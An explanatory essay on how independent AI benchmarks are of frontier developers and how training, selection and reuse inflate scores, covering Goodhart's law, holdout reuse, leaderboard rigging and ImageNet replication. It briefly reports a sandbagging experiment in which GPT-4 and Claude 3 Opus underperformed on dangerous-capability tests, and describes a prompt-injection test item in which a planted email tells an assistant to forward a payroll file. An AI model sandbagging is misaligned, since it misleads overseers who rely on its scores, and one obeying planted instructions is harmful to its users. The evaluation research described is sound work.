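# Independence of AI benchmarks from frontier labs, and what happens to scores under optimisation pressure

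## What a benchmark measures and what makes one independent

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Every model gets the same tasks, so people can compare models by their scores. Some benchmarks test school mathematics, programming, medical knowledge or legal work, and others test safety, such as whether a model refuses to help with a crime.

Benchmark scores matter well outside research. Buyers cannot inspect a model's abilities directly, so they rely on published scores, which also influence researchers, investors and journalists (Dave, Truong and colleagues, *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, 2026). Some companies tie their safeguards to benchmarks. For example, the developer xAI's risk framework sets its thresholds on public benchmarks of dangerous capabilities, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), a review by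 Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues at the European Commission, reports that the EU's AI Act also gives benchmarks a role in checking high-risk systems for accuracy and robustness and in deciding which general-purpose models pose systemic risks.

The companies that train the models (developers, or frontier labs if their models are among the most capable) have a large stake in these scores. Branford and Kraft (2026) point out in *The Benchmark Trap* that high scores bring them downloads, citations and public trust. Developers also have considerable influence over the scores. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) go further in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* and say that frontier companies largely control what gets assessed, who does the testing, who pays and what the public sees. The second paper's four writers belong to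 a foundation for independent evaluation, so they have an interest in the answer, but the steps that produce a score support much of what they say.

### One item and its score

Suppose a university group builds a benchmark of 200 arithmetic problems. One item (a single question or task) reads: "A ferry holds 48 cars and makes seven crossings a day. On Tuesday the captain cancels two of them. How many cars can the ferry carry on Tuesday?" The stored answer is 240. A short program sends the question to the model, picks out the last number in the reply and compares it with 240. The model gets one point for a match and none otherwise. A model with 164 points out of 200 scores 82%.

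*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) splits a test like this into a phenomenon, a task and a metric. In GSM8K, a widely used set of grade-school problems that the ferry question imitates, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to give short answers to word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the stored answer. Errors can arise between the phenomenon and the task, and between the task and the metric. For example, a model that replies "240 cars, against 336 on a normal day" has solved the ferry problem, but the program gives it zero because the last number in the reply is 336.

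That program is part of the harness, which is the software and settings used to test a model, including the prompt, tools, time limit, number of attempts and scoring code. Changing the harness can change a score even when the model stays the same.

The ferry question tests a capability, but a safety item can test which of two easy actions a model chooses. Suppose the model works as an office assistant with access to an email account, and its task is to summarise the day's messages. The testers have planted a message that tells the assistant to forward the payroll file to an outside address. The model passes if it does not forward the file. *PropensityBench* (2025), a test of how models behave under pressure, describes this contrast as the difference between what models can do and what they would do.

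Safety tests also need a judgement about harm. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) gives an example: OpenAI's GPT-5 may count as less safe than the much older GPT-2 because it knows far more and could help someone design a weapon, which GPT-2 could not. The paper reviews 210 safety benchmarks and finds that 79% rely mainly or wholly on pass-or-fail rates. Such rates can give a leaked lunch menu the same weight as a leaked payroll file.

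Tests of dangerous capabilities have features of both. Whether a model can guide a novice through making a pathogen is a question about ability, like the ferry problem, but a high score is bad news for the developer because it may trigger expensive safeguards or delay a release. This gives the developer an incentive to have the model score low. Deliberately underperforming on a test is called sandbagging. Eriksson and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which researchers got GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to sandbag on dangerous-capability tests while maintaining their scores on harmless ones.

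### From the items to the announcement

In the ferry benchmark example, the university group checks its 200 items and publishes them online with their answers. Some months later, a developer announces a new model with a score of 91%. The developer could influence the score at five points between the publication and the announcement.

The earliest is the training data. A language model learns from a large collection of text, much of it from the web, which may include the ferry question and its answer. This is called contamination, and it lets the model recall 240 without multiplying anything. Bean and colleagues consider it likely even when developers act in good faith. Developers can filter their data more or less thoroughly, and a benchmark's makers can keep a holdout of items or answers that they never give to developers.

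After the initial training, developers improve a model by reinforcement learning on practice tasks. The model attempts each task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and the training strengthens whatever led to high scores. Barber and Denain, who gathered answers from 18 people at labs and suppliers for a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, describe a growing market in such tasks, most of which cost $200 to $2,000 each. Some have the same form as known benchmarks. In one common type, the model repairs a piece of software until its tests pass, which is also how the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified works. The company Prime Intellect has offered bounties for practice environments that build on prominent benchmarks. For the ferry test, a developer could buy ten thousand problems about buses, lifts and cable cars, and the model's score would go up without any test item leaking.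 How much the underlying ability improves depends on how far the practice carries over to other kinds of problems, which can't be determined from the score.

Developers also have to choose between the many versions of a model that training produces. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes how the team behind that open model used one large suite of tests to make development decisions and set aside four other benchmarks to guard against overfitting. No outsider enforces this separation. *Pushing on Multilingual Reasoning Models with Language-Mixed Chain-of-Thought* (2025) reports that its developers retrained repeatedly with some benchmarks as a guide, and that their models gained more on those benchmarks than on the ones they had kept apart. The developers attribute part of the gap to the second group being harder, and they defend the practice because they could not have built their dataset without some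 proxy for progress.

Choosing the top scorer also selects for luck. If ten versions would each get 80% of ferry-type problems right in the long run, and their scores vary independently by chance, the best of the ten will typically score about 84% on a 200-item test.

A developer that runs the ferry benchmark itself also chooses the harness, including whether the model gets a calculator and whether it gets one attempt per question or the best of five. Whatever it chooses, its announcement can call the result the model's score on the benchmark.

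Finally, the developer chooses which results to publish, and by launch day it has results on many tests. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) covers 139 model releases from 11 developers in 2025. Of the 231 benchmarks in the release announcements, 63.2% appeared in only one developer's announcements. The study excludes system cards, the longer documents in which developers report test results and safeguards, so the figure describes how companies advertise their models and may not describe how they test them. Still, a reader comparing two models by their announcements will often find few tests in common.

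In this field, optimisation pressure means training, tuning and selecting models towards a particular score. Most of it is ordinary engineering, since nobody can improve a model without measuring it. The worry is that a measure tends to stop measuring well once it becomes a target, which is known as Goodhart's law.

### Five questions about independence

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) calls an evaluation independent if the evaluators can choose their methods, interpret the results and report their findings without undue influence from the developer or the infrastructure provider. In practice, "independent" refers to several arrangements that do not always occur together.

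| Question | What a developer can do if the answer is "the developer" |
|---|---|
| Who writes the items? | Favour tasks that its models already do well |
| Who can see the items? | Train or tune on them, deliberately or by accident |
| Who runs the test? | Choose the harness, and repeat a run until the number looks good |
| Who pays? | Withhold the next contract from a tester whose results embarrass it |
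| Who decides on publication? | Drop or delay a bad result |

Developers hold at least some of these powers over many current tests. In the benchmarks that Baack and colleagues counted, 43.9% of authors work in industry and 39.0% in academia. The industry share was 64.5% among benchmarks new in 2025 that Western developers featured, though "industry" includes companies other than the one under test. On who runs the tests, *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations in 75 system cards and classed 68% as internal.

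A benchmark can be independent in some respects and not in others, as two invented cases show. In the first, a university group writes 300 chemistry questions on a public grant and posts them online with the answers. Each developer runs the test on its own models and announces only the results it likes. Only the writing and funding of this benchmark are independent of the developers. In the second, a developer hires a testing firm to measure its models on legal work. The firm writes the questions, keeps them secret and runs the test with its own harness, but the contract lets the developer veto publication. The test is independent in its writing, secrecy and running, but the developer still pays for it and controls whether the results are published.

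The two benchmarks fail in different ways. The chemistry scores are freely available, but training on the questions may have raised them considerably. The public sees only the legal scores that the developer is happy with, though the scores may be quite accurate. Calling either benchmark "independent" or "not independent" without saying in what respect would hide this difference.

Adan and colleagues distinguish control over a test's design from control over the resources it needs: computing power, data, funding and access to the models. The two were split in a 2025 joint exercise of national AI safety institutes. Kenyan researchers built new tasks on fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili, while Singapore and the United Kingdom led the testing. The records show no case of Kenya running a model. In the twelve African evaluation projects that Adan and colleagues examined,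 control over design without control over resources brought at most partial independence. That finding rests on their own coding of a small sample, but the mechanism is general. Even a tester who runs everything needs the model, and the developer of a closed model decides who gets access and on what terms.

### Construct validity

A benchmark could do well on all five questions and still measure the wrong thing. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability or property it is meant to measure. The idea comes from psychology, where researchers had to measure traits, such as personality, that nobody can observe directly. Eriksson and colleagues describe a model that detected collapsed lungs in X-rays with high accuracy but had learned to detect chest drains, the tubes that doctors insert to treat the collapse. When researchers removed the images with drains, the model's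 performance fell by more than 20%. The test had rewarded a shortcut even though nobody had gamed it.

Bean and colleagues did the most systematic check of how benchmark authors deal with this problem. They started with 46,114 mostly recent papers from leading machine learning and language processing conferences, and selected 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark for language models. Twenty-nine experts reviewed these papers using a common list of questions. Most papers (78.2%) defined what they meant to measure, but 47.8% of the definitions were contested, as with "harmlessness". Only 53.4% of the papers offered any evidence that the benchmark was valid. More than a quarter took at least some of their items from conveniently available data, which can subtly distort a test. For instance, questions from an exam that bans calculators use numbers that make the arithmetic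 easy, so a good score on them does not predict how a model will handle larger numbers.

The figure that drew the most attention was that only 16.0% of the reviewed papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when they compared models. Suppose one model scores 82% on the ferry benchmark's 200 items and a rival scores 79%. With *n* items and a share *p* of correct answers, the standard error of a score is roughly √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which comes to 2.7 percentage points for the first model and 2.9 for the second. If the two results are independent, the difference between them has a standard error of about 4 points, which is more than the 3-point lead. Another 200 questions of the same kind could easily reverse the order. To establish a lead of that size at the usual 95% level, the group would need about 1,300 items, or somewhat fewer if it compared the models question by question.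 Readers of the 84% of papers without such estimates or tests mostly cannot tell which leads are real, though this doesn't mean the published rankings are wrong.

The review reports its limitations. A single expert coded most of the papers, and when two experts coded the same paper, their agreement was only moderate. Because the review draws on conference proceedings, it also misses benchmarks that companies release without formal peer review, where developer influence is the more obvious concern.

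Safety benchmarks have validity problems too. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examines R-Judge, a benchmark in which a model reads records of what AI agents did and labels each one safe or unsafe. Its headline score, F1, combines the share of unsafe records that the model catches with the share of its "unsafe" verdicts that are right. A program that always answers "unsafe" catches every unsafe record, and the share of its verdicts that are right is simply the proportion of records that are unsafe, π. Its F1 is therefore 2π/(1 + π). In R-Judge π is 0.527, so the program scores 0.690. Five of the 21 models in the study scored lower, although all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent.

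Wang and colleagues also compared 18 models on three safety benchmarks and got three different rankings. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, ranked safest on AgentHarm, which tests whether an agent carries out harmful tasks, but was the worst of the 18 at recognising harmless records in R-Judge as harmless. The researchers do not take this as proof that either test is invalid, since the tests cover different behaviour. It is a mistake, though, to treat either one as a measure of safety in general. AgentHarm's score is also based on how much of a harmful task the model completes, not on whether it refused, so a model too weak to finish the task can look safe.

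Eriksson and colleagues reviewed about 110 publications critical of benchmarks from 2014 to 2024, more than half of them from 2023 or later. They sort the criticisms into nine groups, including poor documentation, weak construct validity, commercial incentives, gaming, and saturation, which occurs when a benchmark no longer separates the best models. Their review is a good guide to what can go wrong, but it can't be used to estimate how often problems occur, because they followed citations outward from one well-known critique and kept only papers mainly about the faults of benchmarks. They conclude that benchmarks, at least on their own, cannot currently give policymakers the assurances they want about safety and capability.

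They also insist that the nine problems are connected, and validity and gaming are a clear example. If a model can earn points by finding chest drains, training it for a higher score will make it better at finding them. A secret holdout will not expose the fault if its X-rays come from the same hospitals.

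## Why theory predicts that an optimised score drifts from ability

Goodhart's law comes from a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, in which the economist Charles Goodhart wrote that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control ...". Benchmarks depend on the regularity that, among models nobody has tuned for a test, those with higher scores usually have more of the ability it is meant to measure. A developer that uses the score to decide what to train and what to release puts pressure on that regularity.

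An optimised score can stop tracking ability in several ways, which call for different remedies. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four of them: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

### Four ways for a score to come apart from ability

In regressional Goodhart, the score M is the true ability G plus random error. The model with the highest M tends to have both a high G and a lucky error, so it is usually less able than its score suggests. On a benchmark, the error comes from which questions were on the test and how lucky the model's guesses were. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable because no measure is exact, but people can correct for it. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of theoretical problems about agents that are part of the world they act in, suggests that this is the easiest form of Goodhart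 to beat, using Bayes' theorem. Suppose the true abilities of a group of models have a standard deviation of 4 points, the errors have a standard deviation of 1.8 points, and both follow a normal distribution. Ability then accounts for 4²/(4² + 1.8²), or about 83%, of the variance in scores. A model that scores 10 points above the group's average is therefore likely to be about 8.3 points better than average.

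Extremal Goodhart occurs when a relationship that holds in the ordinary range fails at the extremes. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than its designers allowed for. Suppose that 8 of the 200 stored answers in the ferry test are wrong. A model that makes no mistakes then scores 96%. Up to that point, a higher score is a sign of better arithmetic, but a model can score above it only by reproducing errors in the answer key, most likely because it has memorised them. *Embedded Agency* describes this form as harder to anticipate than the regressional one because the change is sharp.

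In causal Goodhart, someone raises the score without improving the ability it is meant to measure. A teacher can do this by altering grades, and contamination has much the same effect on a model's score. In a milder version, a developer can gain points on the ferry test by training the model to end with the bare answer, because the scoring program reads the last number in each reply. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a study of models trained against an automatic judge, gives another milder example, answer length. Informative answers tend to be both longer and better, so a judge may learn to reward length, and training against that judge then produces longer answers that are no better.

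Adversarial Goodhart requires a second party with its own goals. Manheim and Garrabrant retell the story, possibly a legend, of British officials in India who paid a reward for dead cobras and so encouraged people to breed them. In benchmarking, the tester wants to learn about ability and the developer wants a high score. A developer that buys practice tasks in a benchmark's format, or chooses a favourable harness, is responding to a reward as the cobra breeders did, though it may not be acting dishonestly. Adversarial Goodhart works through the other three mechanisms, for example when a developer tries many versions and publishes the luckiest score.

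In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak law, under which optimising a measure too far is useless for the real goal, from a strong law, under which it is harmful. They prove that the outcome depends on the tail of the distribution of the gap between score and ability, meaning how often very large gaps occur. If very large gaps are extremely rare, most top scorers will still be capable models. If a few models have seen all the answers, the gap has a long tail, and a buyer who insists on the highest score will mostly find those models.

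### How much luck the best of N adds

The regressional effect is the only one whose size we can calculate with simple mathematics. Suppose a developer tests N equally able versions of a model once each on *n* items. In the long run, each version would get a share *p* of such items right. Its score on this test is *p* plus an error, whose typical size is the standard error from the ferry example, *s* = √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

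With 500 items and *p* = 80%, *s* is about 1.8 percentage points. The developer publishes only the highest of the N scores, which exceeds *p* by the largest of the N errors. If the errors are independent and roughly normal, the chance that all of them are below *x* standard errors is Φ(*x*)^N, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The average of the largest error, in standard errors, is then

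*e*(N) = ∫ *x* · N · φ(*x*) · Φ(*x*)^(N−1) d*x*,

where φ is the normal density. For ten versions *e*(N) is 1.54, so the published score is on average 1.54 × 1.8, or about 2.8 points, too high.

Independence of errors is a strong assumption, because versions of one model share most of their training and tend to fail on the same items. If every pair of errors has a correlation *r*, each error can be split into a part that all versions share and a part of its own. The shared part raises or lowers all the scores together, so choosing among them cannot exploit it. The average gain therefore shrinks to *s* · *e*(N) · √(1 − *r*), which at a correlation of 0.75 is half its value under independence.

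| Versions tested | Largest error, in standard errors | Average gain on 500 items, independent errors | Average gain, correlation 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.0 points | 0.5 points |
| 5 | 1.16 | 2.1 points | 1.0 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.8 points | 1.4 points |
| 30 | 2.04 | 3.7 points | 1.8 points |
| 100 | 2.51 | 4.5 points | 2.2 points |

The gain grows slowly with the number of versions, and going from ten to a hundred adds less than two points. It also falls with the square root of the number of items, so a test of 2,000 items would halve every figure in the last two columns. A developer can remove the bias by choosing a version on one set of items and reporting its score on another. Several developers instead tested versions privately on the leaderboard Arena and published the one they preferred.

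When the versions differ in ability, picking the highest scorer tends to pick a more able version. Suppose their abilities have a standard deviation of 4 points, as in the earlier example, and their errors are independent. The highest scorer of ten will score about 6.7 points above average, of which about 5.6 points reflect ability and 1.1 reflect luck. Luck accounts for a larger share late in development, when the remaining candidates are nearly equal in ability.

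An error of one or two points matters when the leading models have similar scores, as they often do. Hu (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, re-scored published runs on eight benchmarks. In the top ten of the 500-task SWE-bench Verified, neighbouring agents differed by less than the errors in the benchmark's tests. When scores are that close, the luck in the table could decide which of two neighbours ranks higher.

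### Using the same holdout again and again

The calculation above assumes that the developer fixes its ten versions before it sees any scores. In practice, developers look at a result, change something and test again. Statisticians call this adaptive analysis, and it can make the score drift much further from ability.

When a developer fixes a list of *k* models in advance and tests them on *n* hidden items, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that any of the *k* scores is wrong by more than ε to 2*k* · exp(−2ε²*n*). With 4,000 items and one model, the score is within 2.1 points of the true value with 95% confidence. With a thousand models, all thousand scores are within 3.6 points with the same confidence. Because the error grows only with the square root of log *k*, one holdout can test a very long list of models.

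The guarantee fails when the choice of the next model depends on earlier scores. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) shows this with an attack that needs no ability. Suppose the test has 4,000 yes-or-no questions and the host returns an exact score for each submission. The attacker submits a thousand sets of random answers, each of which scores close to 50%, then discards those below 50% and combines the rest by majority vote on each question. Each remaining set beats chance by an amount of order 1/√*n*, where *n* is the number of questions. The vote multiplies that advantage by about √*k*, where *k* is the number of sets submitted, so the combined submission beats chance by an amount of order √(*k*/*n*). In this example it scores about 61%, although the same method would score 50% on new questions.

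No developer would build a language model this way, but a developer that tries many small changes and keeps whatever raises the score also extracts information about the hidden answers, though less efficiently.

*Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2014) studies the general problem, in which an analyst asks a series of questions about a dataset and chooses each one in light of earlier answers. If the host replies with plain averages, the number of questions it can safely answer grows only in proportion to the number of data points. This fits the attack, whose advantage becomes large when *k* is comparable with *n*. The host can safely answer more questions if it adds a little random noise to each answer. With a simple, practical method of this kind, the number grows roughly with *n*². In principle it can grow exponentially, but under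 standard cryptographic assumptions no efficient algorithm can achieve that in general.

The noise comes from differential privacy, a technique for publishing statistics about a group without revealing much about any member. If no single test item has much influence on the answers, the analyst cannot learn much about particular items, and so cannot fit a model to them. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) turned this into a procedure called Thresholdout in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*. It compares a model's result on the training data with its result on the holdout. If the two are close, the analyst learns only that; if they differ, the analyst gets the holdout result with noise added. An analyst who rarely overfits can therefore keep using the same holdout for a very long time.

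Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder for public leaderboards, where people mainly want to know the best score so far. The host chooses a step size, say one percentage point, and then does the following for each submission:

1. It computes the submission's score on the hidden items.
2. It compares this score with the best one it has published for that participant.
3. If the new score is higher by more than the step, the host publishes it, rounded to the nearest step.
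4. Otherwise it publishes the old best score again.

If a participant's best score is 82% and their next submission gets 82.6%, they still see 82%. If a later submission gets 83.4%, they see 83%. The participant never sees the small fluctuations that the random-answer attack relies on.

The proof works by counting the models a participant could ever submit. With steps of one point, the published score can rise at most about a hundred times, however many submissions there are. This limits the number of possible sequences of replies from the host. Since each submission depends on the earlier replies, it also limits the number of possible models. The host can treat these models as one list fixed in advance, so the error again grows only mildly, with log *k*. Blum and Hardt prove that with a suitable step the error is at most of order (log(*kn*)/*n*)^(1/3), and that no method can do better than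 order (log *k*/*n*)^(1/2). Hardt (2017), in *Climbing a shaky ladder*, narrowed the gap with a randomised version whose error falls as 1/*n*^0.4. He also showed that any further improvement would bring progress on the general problem of adaptive estimation, which has proved difficult to achieve.

The Ladder does this by withholding some information, so a participant never learns how good a failed submission was. It also requires someone other than the participant to hold the answers, because a developer with its own copy of a benchmark can score its models as often and as exactly as it likes.

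### Why reuse has often done less damage than the bounds allow

Blum and Hardt also tested the Ladder on records from a real machine learning contest on Kaggle, in which about 200 teams made 1,785 valid submissions predicting the quality of photographs. The public leaderboard used 3,600 items, and the final ranking used 8,400 others. If the teams had overfitted, their public scores would have been better than their final ones. Among the 50 leading submissions, the public scores were slightly worse, probably because the public items happened to be a little harder. The Ladder and Kaggle's ordinary leaderboard produced almost the same ranking.

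One contest is weak evidence, but other studies have found a similar pattern. Roelofs, Shankar and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, found little evidence of substantial overfitting in more than a hundred Kaggle competitions. van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, deliberately broke the textbook rule against using test data to choose training settings, on several small image and language tasks. Scores did rise, but often by a small amount compared with other sources of noise. In many cases, tuning on test data picked the same model as the proper procedure, and the ranking of models barely changed.

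One explanation, suggested by Blum and Hardt, is that people who use a holdout only to check whether a new model clearly beats the old one are in effect following the Ladder's rule without knowing it. Another is that the top entries' scores are correlated. In the photograph contest, the top 50 scores moved together when the researchers split the data in different ways, apparently because the best entries made much the same mistakes. The formula for the best of N implies that picking the best of such entries adds little to the score.

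Moritz Hardt, who co-wrote several of these papers, has since written a book on the question, *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025). In an essay of the same title for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, he writes that benchmarks "shouldn't have worked and, yet, they did". Statistical theory required a locked test set, but researchers put theirs on the internet for anyone to use. ImageNet, a benchmark for recognising objects in photographs, still guided real improvements for nearly a decade.

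Hardt argues that model rankings carry over to new data much better than scores do. Popular models rank in largely the same order on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, as on ImageNet. Researchers also built a dataset called ImageNot from noisy web images, matching ImageNet in size but making it as different as they could otherwise. When they trained the main models of the ImageNet era on it from scratch, the ranking was the same. But accuracy figures do not carry over even between similar datasets. If every model's score is inflated by a similar amount, the order can still be right.

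Hardt does not expect rankings to stay reliable automatically. The ImageNet competitors all trained on the same data, but language models train on large parts of the web, and nobody outside the developer knows how much test-like material each has seen. A worse model may score higher because it trained on more of this material, which distorts the ranking as well as the scores. Hardt proposes giving every model the same task-specific training before the test, so that all are equally prepared. The introduction to Quanta Magazine's interview with him, *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), summarises his view of today's benchmarks as "fundamentally broken — but not unfixable".

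### Specialising in what the test covers

Selection luck and the damage from reuse both shrink as a test gets longer. In *Strategic Evaluation*, a paper for the 2026 NeurIPS conference, Truong, Wang and colleagues study a problem that would remain even with an unlimited supply of fresh questions. Without any leak, the developer still knows what kinds of task the test includes and has a reason to neglect everything else.

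The theory treats benchmarking as a game between a tester and a developer. Each task *f* in a large set has a weight μ(*f*) for how much it matters to society, and a model's value to society is its weighted average performance over the whole set. The tester knows only some of the tasks, and the developer may know others, since large companies have their own private tests. The tester moves first and announces how it will choose tasks and compute the score. The developer then chooses the model that it expects to score best. Finally, the tester draws the tasks and publishes the result.

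Suppose people need arithmetic and legal drafting equally often, and that a model's skills *a* and *b* must satisfy *a*² + *b*² = 1 because training resources are limited. If the test covers only arithmetic, the developer maximises the score with *a* = 1 and *b* = 0, which gives users an average skill of 0.5 across their tasks. An even split would give them 0.71. Optimising the score therefore makes the model worse for its users, even though the test measures arithmetic perfectly.

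Truong and colleagues prove that no fixed, published list of tasks can rule this out if the tester is unaware of some tasks that matter. They suppose that the list is missing one task that matters a great deal and favours a different model from the one that wins the test. The proof shows that a bad case always exists, but not that it is common or how large the loss is in practice. The example also depends heavily on the limit on total skill. If practice at arithmetic made a model better at drafting contracts, the conflict could disappear.

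Their remedy is for the tester to pick a task at random and keep it secret until the developer has committed to a model. The developer then prepares for every task it thinks might come up, even ones the tester has never thought of. The loss to society is at most 4*B* · TV, where *B* is the largest possible difference between two models on any task. TV, the total variation distance, runs from 0 to 1 and measures how far the developer's expectations about the test differ from what matters to society. If they match perfectly, there is no loss. Since no loss can exceed *B* anyway, the bound provides no information once TV reaches 0.25.

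A score based on one random task is too noisy for a leaderboard. Testing *k* tasks reduces the variance roughly in proportion to 1/*k*, but it also shows the developer *k* more tasks in every round. After enough rounds, the developer can predict what the tester asks and specialise again. To prevent this, the tester has to keep finding and filling gaps in its coverage, for example by using reports of failures that no benchmark predicted. The faster it does so, the more tasks it can safely reveal. When the researchers simulated the game with tasks based on the results of 48 models on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, the worst combination was to reveal many tasks and update rarely, which they note many benchmarks do by default.

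The whole argument depends on what developers believe about a secret test, and nobody can measure those beliefs reliably. Truong and colleagues also acknowledge that private tests are harder for the public to audit.

### How many datasets it takes to top a leaderboard

Many leaderboards combine results from dozens of datasets. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) treats such a leaderboard as an election in which the datasets are voters and the models are candidates. Training a model on a dataset's test items is then like bribing a voter to rank a candidate higher. The paper examines how many datasets a developer must train a model on to put it in first place.

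Which datasets a developer should train on first to climb a leaderboard depends on how the leaderboard combines results. If it uses a simple average, the developer should start with the datasets where its model has the most room to improve. Suppose a model averages 70% over 57 subjects and the leader averages 80%. The model is 57 × 10 = 570 points behind. If it scores 60% in at least 15 subjects, training on those 15 can add up to 40 points each, or 600 in total, which is enough to overtake the leader.

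Mean win rate instead takes the share of models that a model equals or beats on each dataset and averages these shares. A perfect score on a dataset can only move the model to first place there, so a model already third out of 22 gains at most two places, however many points it adds. The study also examined the median score and pairwise majority, under which the winner must match or beat each rival on at least half of the datasets.

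Gordienko and colleagues calculated how many datasets each model needs on two real leaderboards. One ranks 22 models on MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects. The other ranks 4,507 models on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 24 reasoning tasks. The table gives the number for the median model.

| Rule for combining results | MMLU, 57 subjects | BIG-Bench Hard, 24 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 16 (28%) | 13 (54%) |
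| Median score | 23 (40%) | 12 (50%) |
| Pairwise majority | 29 (51%) | 12 (50%) |
| Mean win rate | 44.5 (78%) | 22 (92%) |

The median model is usually far from first place, but the temptation is greatest near the top. On MMLU, 3 of 22 models (14%) could reach first place with five subjects or fewer under the average score, compared with 1 of 22 (5%) under mean win rate. Both counts include the existing leader, so five subjects would be enough for two challengers under the average score and none under mean win rate. The sample is small, and the 95% interval around the 14% runs from 0% to 32%.

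The paper also proves that finding the cheapest set of datasets is NP-hard under mean win rate, so no known method solves every large case efficiently. This difficulty offers little protection in practice, since the researchers computed exact answers for both leaderboards with standard software.

The analysis assumes that training on a dataset raises the model's score on it to 100% and never lowers its other scores. Both assumptions favour the developer, who would need more datasets without them. The analysis also assumes that training on one subject doesn't improve scores on the others. If physics questions help with engineering, for example, the analysis could overestimate how many datasets the developer needs.

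A model's win rate depends on which other models are on the list, so adding a few weak models can change the order at the top. Partly for this reason, HELM, the project whose MMLU results the study used, switched from mean win rates to average scores for a newer leaderboard in 2025. According to the study's figures, however, this change makes the ranking easier to rig.

### Size of the effect, and whether practice builds ability

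All these results need inputs that outsiders usually cannot see. The formula for the best of N requires the number of versions a developer tried and the correlation between their errors. With ten versions and a 500-item test, the average inflation could be anywhere from almost nothing to 2.8 points, depending on that correlation. The worst-case bounds for adaptive reuse are correct, but inflation on Kaggle was usually much smaller. Neither calculation covers contamination, which can inflate a score by as much as the share of questions the model could answer only because it had seen them.

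Theory also cannot determine when training for a test improves the underlying ability. The developer that buys ten thousand transport problems for the ferry test may get a model that is better at arithmetic in general, or one that has learned only that such questions usually involve a cancelled trip. Manheim and Garrabrant similarly point out that when a teacher drills pupils in exam technique, the pupils' scores become a poorer guide to what they know, but the pupils are not necessarily worse off. In the game that Truong and colleagues describe, the developer's model improves at the tested tasks, and the harm comes from what the developer neglects.

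New questions can help show what the practice achieved. If the model does equally well on unpublished transport problems, it did not merely memorise the old ones. If it also does better on problems about wages and recipes, the practice has probably improved its arithmetic.

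## Experiments with fresh test questions and controlled training

The most direct check for an inflated score is to write a second test by the same method and give both tests to the same models. Suppose the university group writes 200 new ferry-type problems, and a model that scored 91% on the published set scores 80% on the new one. The developer may have fitted the model to the old questions, but the new questions may also be harder, or the difference may be due to chance.

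Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, write the gap as a sum of these parts. In terms of accuracy,

*A*₁ − *A*₂ = (*A*₁ − *P*₁) + (*P*₁ − *P*₂) + (*P*₂ − *A*₂),

where *A*₁ and *A*₂ are the model's scores on the old and new tests, and *P*₁ and *P*₂ are the scores it would get on an endless supply of questions of each kind. The first bracket is the adaptivity gap, which grows when developers tune to the old questions. The second is the distribution gap, the difference in difficulty between the two kinds of question. The third is sampling error, whose likely size depends on the number of new questions. A single model's scores cannot separate the first two brackets, so the researchers compared many models.

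### The rebuilt ImageNet test

By 2019, researchers had been tuning image classifiers on the public ImageNet and CIFAR-10 tests for almost ten years. Recht and colleagues built a new version of each test. For ImageNet, they went back to Flickr, the original source, and collected photographs uploaded in about the same period. They paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to pick out the photographs that showed a given object, using instructions close to the original ones. The new ImageNet test had 10,000 images, and the new CIFAR-10 test had 2,000.

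Every model scored lower on the new images, by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet. The best ImageNet model fell from 83% to 72%. Yet the models finished in almost the same order, and their ImageNet scores lay close to a straight line:

new score = 1.11 × old score − 20.2.

A 10-point lead on the old test therefore became a lead of about 11 points on the new one. On CIFAR-10, where the slope was 1.69, it became a lead of about 17 points. Later models tended to lose less accuracy than earlier ones. If tuning had caused the drops, later models should have lost the most, because they came after more years of it. Recht and colleagues conclude that harder images are the likelier cause, although they cannot exclude overfitting that raised every model's score by about the same amount.

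They also give a simple model of how harder images could produce this pattern. Each classifier has a skill *s*, each image has a difficulty, and the chance of a correct answer is Φ(skill − difficulty). If the difficulties follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the classifier's accuracy is Φ((*s* − μ)/√(σ² + 1)). Suppose two classifiers score 80% and 90% when μ is 0 and σ is 1. If μ rises to 0.5, they score 69% and 82%. Their ranking stays the same and the better classifier loses less, although neither has overfitted.

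Small changes in how the researchers chose images had a large effect on accuracy. They built three ImageNet tests from the same pool of correctly labelled photographs, varying how often workers had selected the images. On the test whose images were selected by 73% of workers on average, close to the original test's 71%, accuracy was 11.8 points lower than on the original. On the test with an average of 93%, it was 2.1 points higher.

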